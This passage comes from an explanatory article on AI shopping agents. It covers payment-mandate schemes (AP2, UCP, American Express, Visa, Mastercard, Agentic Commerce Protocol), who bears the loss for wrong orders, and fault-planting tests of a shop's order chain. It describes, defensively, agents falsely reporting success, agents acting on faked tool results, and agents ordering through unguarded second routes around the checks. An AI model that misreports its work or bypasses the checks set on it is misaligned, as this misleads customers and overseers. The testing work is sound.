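The agent's earlier error of 45.00 can't appear in the signed checkout, because the shop calculates that total. It could still appear in the payment mandate, because the agent assembles its contents and 45.00 is within the limit of 60.00. UCP requires the payment processor to check that the payment mandate belongs to the checkout, and this check has to include the amount.

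No later check can correct a mistake in the limits. Suppose the customer asks for two widgets, but the agent prepares a mandate for three with a cap of 90.00, and the customer signs without noticing. An order for three at 81.00 then passes. Only the customer knows how many they want and the most they will pay, so they should see the limits beside their original request, or type the quantity and cap into a form that the model can't edit.

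An agent might also use the same limits twice, at two shops. AP2 forbids it to present another open mandate until it has received a rejection for the previous one. This rule relies on the agent's side to comply, although AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker. Neither shop can see the other's order, but the credential provider can see both payments, so it is better placed to stop the second.

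The new EU regulation has a comparable arrangement for recurring bank transfers. In the Council of the European Union's text, a payer can authorise their bank to make a series of transfers when the payee requests them. An agreement between payer and payee sets the frequency and the amounts, or the circumstances in which the amounts can vary. The payer must complete strong authentication when setting this up, but not for each transfer. The arrangement would suit a monthly widget delivery from one shop better than a single purchase where the agent picks the shop.

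### American Express and the other schemes

American Express published a framework called Intent Intelligence on 13 October 2026. As ABC Money describes it, the agent's software first sends American Express the customer's instructions and limits, such as the merchant and a maximum budget. After the customer verifies their identity and approves the instructions and limits, the system creates an Intent ID and a Proof of Intent Token. The agent's software uses the token to obtain a payment credential that replaces the card number. Both identifiers stay with the purchase so that it can be checked against what the customer approved.

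The card issuer thus receives the approved instructions before the purchase, not only when someone disputes it. What the issuer can check depends on how much it knows about the order. American Express' *The next generation of commerce* lists a separate Cart Context specification, which would cover the cart's contents, as still under development. Without those details, the issuer could see that 38.88 is under a budget of 60.00, but not that the purchase is for covers instead of widgets.

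American Express told the trade publication Digital Commerce 360 that the framework had no live integrations at launch, so there is no evidence yet of how many errors it stops.

It is designed to work with Amex Agent Purchase Protection, the company's promise to cover agent errors. ABC Money quotes terms that limit the promise considerably. The promise applies "in the future", to purchases by a registered agent that has sent American Express the customer's authenticated intent. The cardholder must first try to return the goods where possible. Claims may also fail if the intent is "subjective or non-verifiable", such as "best" or "really nice".

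This exclusion reflects a difficulty for every scheme here. If a customer asks for "the best widget under 60.00", software can check the price limit, but it can't look up which widget is best in any system of record. Laurence Booth, chief executive of the British payments group Trust Payments, told ABC Money that establishing what the customer authorised in such cases is a challenge for the whole industry. An assistant can avoid the problem by suggesting a few widgets and letting the customer choose one before anything is signed. The mandate then contains a product code, which software can check.

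Visa Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard Agent Pay were both announced in April 2025 with tokens that replace the card number when an agent pays. In Visa's launch design, the customer also sets spending limits and conditions, which Visa uses to control the agent's payments. According to Eco, Visa's separate Trusted Agent Protocol puts the agent's signed identity into the agent's web requests. The shop can use the signature to identify the agent, but the signature is not evidence of what the customer wanted to buy, such as two widgets rather than three.

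OpenAI and Stripe launched the Agentic Commerce Protocol in autumn 2025. In the original version, the customer confirmed the order, delivery and payment details with a button in ChatGPT, and the agent received a payment token limited to that shop and amount. The shop kept control of the order and could decline it. This resembles AP2 with the customer present, except that the customer does not sign a mandate.

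| Scheme | What the customer confirms | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| AP2 and UCP, customer present | The exact order | Shop, credential provider and payment processor |
| AP2, customer absent | Limits on the order and the payment | Shop and credential provider |
| American Express Intent Intelligence | Instructions and limits, such as merchant and budget | American Express |
| Visa Intelligent Commerce, at launch | Spending limits and conditions | Visa |
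| Mastercard Agent Pay, at launch | Use of the card by a registered agent | Mastercard |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol, at launch | The exact order | Shop and payment processor |

The schemes may grow more alike. American Banker's *Amex tries to 'grease the skids' for agentic commerce* names American Express and Mastercard among the contributors to AP2. For now, a shop that accepts several of them can't assume a valid payment token means the customer has seen the final order. It should keep its own confirmation record for each purchase, or a record of the limits the customer signed.

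### Who bears the loss

In the European Union, the answer depends largely on whether the customer authorised the payment. If they didn't, their payment provider must refund it. According to The Paypers, the new regulation gives the provider until the end of the next business day to do so, unless it has objective grounds to suspect fraud or gross negligence. A customer who confirmed three widgets for 81.00 has probably authorised the payment, even if they wanted two. Their better remedy is the EU right to return most online purchases within 14 days.

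The rules differ when the customer gave the right instructions and a payment company carried them out wrongly. Under the Council's text, if a payment initiation provider is involved, the customer's bank first refunds the defective payment, then recovers the money from the provider if the provider was responsible. The provider must prove that it recorded the payment accurately and that no technical fault on its side caused the error. A company that runs a shopping assistant isn't automatically such a provider, so this protection may not cover the assistant's own mistakes.

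Booth says the United Kingdom's payment and dispute rules largely assume that a person makes and authorises the purchase. That leaves room for argument when an agent exceeds its instructions.

US federal law limits a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to 50 dollars, but use counts as authorised if the person using the card had actual, implied or apparent authority. It is unclear how this applies when a customer lets software shop and it buys the wrong thing. Contracts such as Target's terms and American Express's promise partly settle this question, in opposite ways.

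## Testing the whole chain and the errors it lets through

A shop can test the chain by fault planting, which means putting known errors into test orders and recording which step stops each one. Real errors alone would be a poor test because the shop has no record of the ones nobody noticed.

### A test procedure

Staff need a copy of the shop's system connected to the payment company's test service, so that no real money moves. For each test order, they then:

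1. write down what the customer wants and what the correct result is, before the model sees the request;
2. run the order without a fault;
3. run it again with one planted fault, at the point where that fault would really arise;
4. check that the fault took effect;
5. record which step stopped the order, if any, and have code compare the saved order, the charge and the message to the customer with the correct result.

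Testers should put a wrong product code in the model's tool call, but test a price change by editing the catalogue after the confirmation panel has opened.

Comparing a faulted run with a clean one shows how much the planted fault adds to the error rate. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) ran 1,085 pairs of clean and faulted runs with seven older models on simulated calendar, weather and medical tasks. In the faulted run, software replaced one value in the model's first tool call with a wrong value of the right type, such as Manchester for London. The error rate was 74.5% with the fault, but already 52.4% without it.

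Recording the correct result separately also matters because test data can contain mistakes. In Gurram's audit, 360 of 945 stored answer keys contradicted the request, often because the program that generated the tasks had picked a value twice. Code should make the comparison because models are poor at it. When a panel of three language models judged the same pairs, their judgments showed the error rate rising by only 2.5 percentage points instead of 22.

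Step 4 prevents a misleading pass. Gemini-2.0-Flash ran no tools in 165 of its 175 faulted runs, so there was usually nothing to corrupt, and the model seemed almost immune to the planted errors.

Software can plant the faults. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) describes MCP-Injector, a program that sits between an agent and its tools and can alter the tools' responses, for example by replacing a word. It logs each call and can repeat the same schedule of faults. It can also pass everything through unchanged, so runs without faults use the same setup. The chain being tested must not have access to the list of planted faults, or to labels that reveal them, such as "wrong price" on a test order. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) keeps its list in a separate file that the fault detector never reads.

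### Which step should stop which fault

The table gives the expected result for seven faults in the widget order. A dash means that the order never gets that far.

| Planted fault | Field validation | Read-back and confirmation | State hash at commit | Single execution and result check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed value: quantity "two" as text | Stops it | – | – | – |
| Wrong total: 45.00 for 54.00 | Stops it | – | – | – |
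| Valid but wrong product: the widget cover's complete code | Misses it | May stop it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Wrong customer of the same name | Misses it | May stop it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Price changed after display | Misses it | Misses it | Stops it | – |
| Duplicate execution: the customer presses twice | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Stops it |
| False report of success: "Done" without an order | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Stops it |

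Code should stop five of the seven every time. The wrong product and the wrong customer get through unless a person notices them.

Staff should record which step caught each error as well as the outcome. If a customer catches a wrong total, the order fails as it should, but field validation is broken. Switching off one step at a time also shows what each step contributes. In *Beyond Approved Actions*, EffectMatch rejected 117 wrong results in its strictest test but saved all of them when the comparison of results was switched off. If switching off a step changes nothing, either another step catches the same faults or the test lacks a fault that only this step would stop.

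When a system falsely reports success, it also matters when the agent checks. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) used an airline system set up to ignore a requested booking change but tell the agent that it had succeeded. In 101 of 141 runs, the agent carried on as if the change had gone through. GPT-5.6 Luna reread the booking before continuing in all 29 of its runs and was misled once. DeepSeek-V4-Pro never reread it in 30 runs and was misled every time. In a sample of 120 runs that also included other kinds of fault, a schema validator detected none of the planted faults because the false data had the right format.

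In 27 of the 101 misled runs, the agent saw the unchanged booking only after it had relied on the false report. It then dropped the claim in 26 of those runs, but by then a real customer might have closed the chat. For this reason, He and colleagues recommend recording separately whether a system prevented an error, corrected what it had said, or repaired the effects. The widget shop should test that its result check finishes before the customer gets any message.

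### Counting wrongful rejections

The test must count the correct orders the chain rejects as well as the planted faults it stops, because a chain that rejected every order would stop every fault. Suppose 100 of 10,000 orders are wrong, and validation stops 90 of them but also rejects 1% of the 9,900 correct ones. Then 99 of its 189 rejections, more than half, would be mistakes.

False alarms make up a larger share of rejections as errors become rarer. *The First Positive* (2022) works through the example of a test for a condition that affects one person in 250,000. If the test gives one false alarm per 13,000 healthy people, only 4.9% of positive results are right. A better model can therefore make a fixed set of checks look worse, because most of the remaining rejections will be false alarms.

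One of Gurram's safeguards withheld any answer containing a number that no tool had returned. By a rough scoring method, only 24% of the 62 answers it withheld were wrong, compared with 56% of answers given without the safeguard. One problem was that it treated list numbering and parts of dates as unsupported numbers.

The clean orders should include unusual but correct ones, such as 40 widgets for a school, a gift sent to a new address, or an order whose total depends on how the shop rounds tax. Past orders that customers neither changed nor returned are an easy source of ordinary ones.

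### A misunderstood request

If the model stages three widgets instead of two and the customer presses the button without noticing, every later check passes, because the shop carries out exactly what the customer confirmed.

The customer usually notices the mistake when the parcel arrives, and then returns a widget. The request quoted in the panel gives them a chance to notice it earlier.

A delay before packing gives shoppers another chance to cancel. In *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors*, Spector, Grauer and colleagues (2026) examined hospital records and found that more than half of the cancellations made within 12 hours came in the first 30 minutes. Shoppers may take longer, since they don't have the order system open all day as clinicians do. But waiting half an hour is little trouble for a shop, and an email with a "Cancel" button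 would prompt the customer to look again.

A bank transfer involves no goods that can be returned, so a payment service could hold transfers to new payees for a few hours. Another option is escrow, where a third party keeps the money until the goods arrive. Mao and colleagues describe a protocol from Virtuals Protocol, a platform for AI agents, in which an "evaluator" agent decides whether a delivery meets the agreed terms before the seller gets paid. This wouldn't help with the widgets, because the agreed terms specify three, so the customer would have to evaluate the delivery instead.

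### A wrong entry in the system of record

If the catalogue lists a price as 20.50 instead of 25.00, the error passes every step, because the validator, the panel and the hash all use the catalogue price. The customer has no reason to object to a total of 44.28.

A price that is too low may show up as a sudden rise in orders or a fall in profit, and one that is too high may bring complaints or just fewer sales. A packer discovers a wrong stock figure when there is one widget on the shelf instead of three. A daily comparison of orders with payments won't reveal the wrong price, since both contain 44.28.

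The model is also unlikely to detect bad data returned by a tool. *AgentCheck* (2026) tested five agent set-ups built on older models such as GPT-4.1 mini. On average, they passed 92% of the tests in which a tool failed outright but only 48% of those in which it returned bad data.

A second source helps if it is independent, as the supplier's price list would be. The shop's website isn't independent if it takes its prices from the catalogue. The shop can also require a second employee to approve any price change above 15%. That would catch the drop from 25.00 to 20.50, which is 18%, but it would add some work whenever there is a real sale. To check stock figures, someone has to count the items on the shelf.

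### A valid value for the wrong person or thing

Suppose an employee asks the assistant to order two widgets for Anna Berg, and the shop has two customers with that name. The model picks the wrong one. That customer's account, address and card are all real, and the panel shows the expected name.

The shop learns of the mistake when one Anna Berg disputes a charge and the other asks where her widgets are. The login prevents this mistake when customers order for themselves. When staff order for them, the panel needs a second identifier, such as the street or the date of the last order, which the employee should check with the caller.

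Hospitals have studied this error in orders placed for the wrong patient. Clinicians place over 99.9% of orders for the right patient, but the rest still amount to about 600,000 wrong-patient orders a year in the United States, according to *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record*. In its data on 2.6 million orders, the rate of such errors was significantly lower when the screen showed the patient's photograph. In *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*, Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024) found that in a children's hospital system, the odds that a clinician would cancel an order and place it for another patient were 40% lower when the record had a photograph. Both studies were observational, so the photographs may not explain the whole difference.

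A shop could use the same idea for products. Pictures of a widget cover and a widget are easier to tell apart than the codes W-171 and W-117. The pictures would have to come from the catalogue.

### A second route to the same action

The chain protects only the orders that pass through it. The agent may still have access to an old ordering tool, or a script for bulk orders may write straight to the order table. An agent that can run code or use a browser might call the payment company directly or order through the ordinary website.

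Daily reconciliation reveals these orders. Code lists the day's orders, charges, stock changes and confirmation records, and matches them by order number. If there are 10,000 charges and only 9,996 have a confirmation record, four charges either took another route or lost their records, and staff can look into them. By then the money has moved, so it is better to close the routes in advance:

- Only the commit function may write to the order table.
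- Only the outbox program has the payment company's key.
- Staff remove old tools from the agent's list instead of telling the model not to use them.

Permissions can change later, so the shop has to repeat the check. *Beyond Approved Actions* reports a test in which a database account gained an extra permission after the initial check. EffectMatch blocked the save in all 20 runs when it checked again just before saving, and saved the result in all 20 when it relied on the earlier check. Staff can test the shop similarly by trying every known route with the agent's own login and confirming that all but the official one fail.

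### Why the layers don't multiply neatly

Suppose validation misses 10% of wrong orders and customers miss 40%. Multiplying the two rates gives the correct share that gets past both, 4%, only if the misses are independent. The table shows what happens to 1,000 wrong orders in two cases.

| | Independent misses | The same faults defeat both |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong orders | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Missed by validation | 100 | 100 |
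| Then accepted by customers | 40 | 100 |
| Share that gets through | 4% | 10% |

In the right-hand column, the 100 orders that validation misses all have a wrong catalogue price. Customers accept every one because the panel shows the same price and they don't know the correct one. If customers saw all 1,000 orders, they would still accept 400, so testing each step separately would give 10% for validation and 40% for customers in both cases.

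The correct calculation is validation's miss rate multiplied by the customers' miss rate on the faulty orders that validation missed. The customers' miss rate on these orders is probably higher than their average miss rate, because validation removes the obvious mistakes, such as an order for 2,000 widgets, and leaves the plausible ones. A shop should therefore test its customers on faults that have passed validation, mixed with many correct orders so that participants don't become unusually alert.

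Adding a language model as another reviewer has the same limitation. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same errors, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) reports that when two models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

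Song planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two separate reviews by the model that wrote the 30 items found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%. However, the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. Song, the only author, also excluded one set of reviews because it was unclear where they came from.

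For the widget order, using a different data source probably matters more than using a different model. Two models that read 20.50 from the same catalogue will both approve the order, while simple code that reads the supplier's price list will not.

### What a test without misses supports

If the chain misses a share *p* of faults, the chance that it misses none of *n* independent planted faults is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest miss rate that the test can't rule out at 95% confidence:

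```
(1 - p)^n = 0.05
p ≈ -ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n
```

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this formula, for samples above 30, to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. If the shop plants 300 faults and the chain stops them all, the miss rate could still be as high as about 1%. To claim a limit of 0.1%, the shop would need to plant 3,000 faults and the chain would have to stop every one. If the chain misses one fault in 300, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

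The same formula applies to wrongful rejections. If 300 clean orders all pass, the chain may still reject 1% of correct orders. In the earlier example, that rate produced more false alarms than real ones, so the shop should test with several thousand clean orders.

A large number of tests can support less than it seems to:

- The limit applies to the mixture of faults in the test. If the 300 are spread evenly over the seven types in the table, each type has about 43, and the limit for any one type is about 7%.
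- Repeating the same fault adds little when ordinary code does the checking, because the code will give the same result each time. EffectMatch's 117 rejections, for example, were 39 cases run three times each. The formula gives about 2.6% for 117 independent tests but about 8% for 39.
- The planted faults have to resemble the real ones. A thousand malformed quantities reveal nothing about customers with the same name, and no test covers a fault that nobody thought to plant.

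The shop should expect customers to miss some wrong orders when they check them, and should estimate how often this happens. If test participants accept 120 of 300 wrong orders, the estimated miss rate is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 34% to 46%. The interval would be wider if the same few people made all 300 decisions.

### Measures to watch in use

Models, catalogues and customers' habits change after the test, so the shop needs to keep measuring. Most of the useful figures are already in its logs.

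| Measure | A rise may mean | A fall may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Rejections by cause, per 10,000 orders | A worse model version, or a faulty rule | A better model, or a check that no longer runs |
| Corrections at confirmation | More misread requests | Fewer mistakes, or customers who no longer read the panel |
| Time to confirm | A confusing panel | Approval out of habit |
| Reversals, such as returns and refunds | More wrong orders getting through | Fewer wrong orders, or a harder returns process |
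| Disputed charges | Wrong customers, duplicates or a second route | Fewer errors, or quicker refunds by the shop |

A single measure is hard to interpret. A fall in corrections at confirmation can mean that the model is making fewer mistakes or that customers are catching fewer of them. If corrections fall from 30 to 15 per 10,000 orders while returns of wrong orders rise from 20 to 35 over the same orders, the total is still 50, so the model is making as many mistakes as before and customers are catching fewer of them. The shop should count returns and disputes by order date, because they can arrive weeks later.

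Hospitals have an automated way to measure ordering errors that a shop could copy. Software searches the logs for a clinician who places an order, cancels it and soon places it again with one detail changed. The changed detail indicates the type of error. Garrod, Fox and Rutter (2023), in *Automated search methods for identifying wrong patient order entry*, list this among the main automated methods in the 15 papers they reviewed.

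In the hospital system that Spector and colleagues studied, clinicians placed 21.4 million orders in 2018 and cancelled 1.8% of them within 30 minutes. They placed 112,114 of the cancelled orders again for the same patient with a changed detail, such as the dose, and 11,537 for a different patient. The widget shop could likewise count customers who cancel an order for three widgets and order two within half an hour.

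Some of those customers will have changed their minds. The hospital researchers check for this by telephoning clinicians shortly after the event to ask whether the original order was a mistake. A shop could ask a sample of customers the same question. It should leave out orders that the server cancelled after a price change, because otherwise every catalogue update would inflate the count of mistakes. The count also omits errors that nobody notices, so it can't replace tests with planted faults.

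The shop should record the model version with each order and repeat the planted test before switching to a new version. Otherwise, the first sign of a worse model may be a rise in returns several weeks later.
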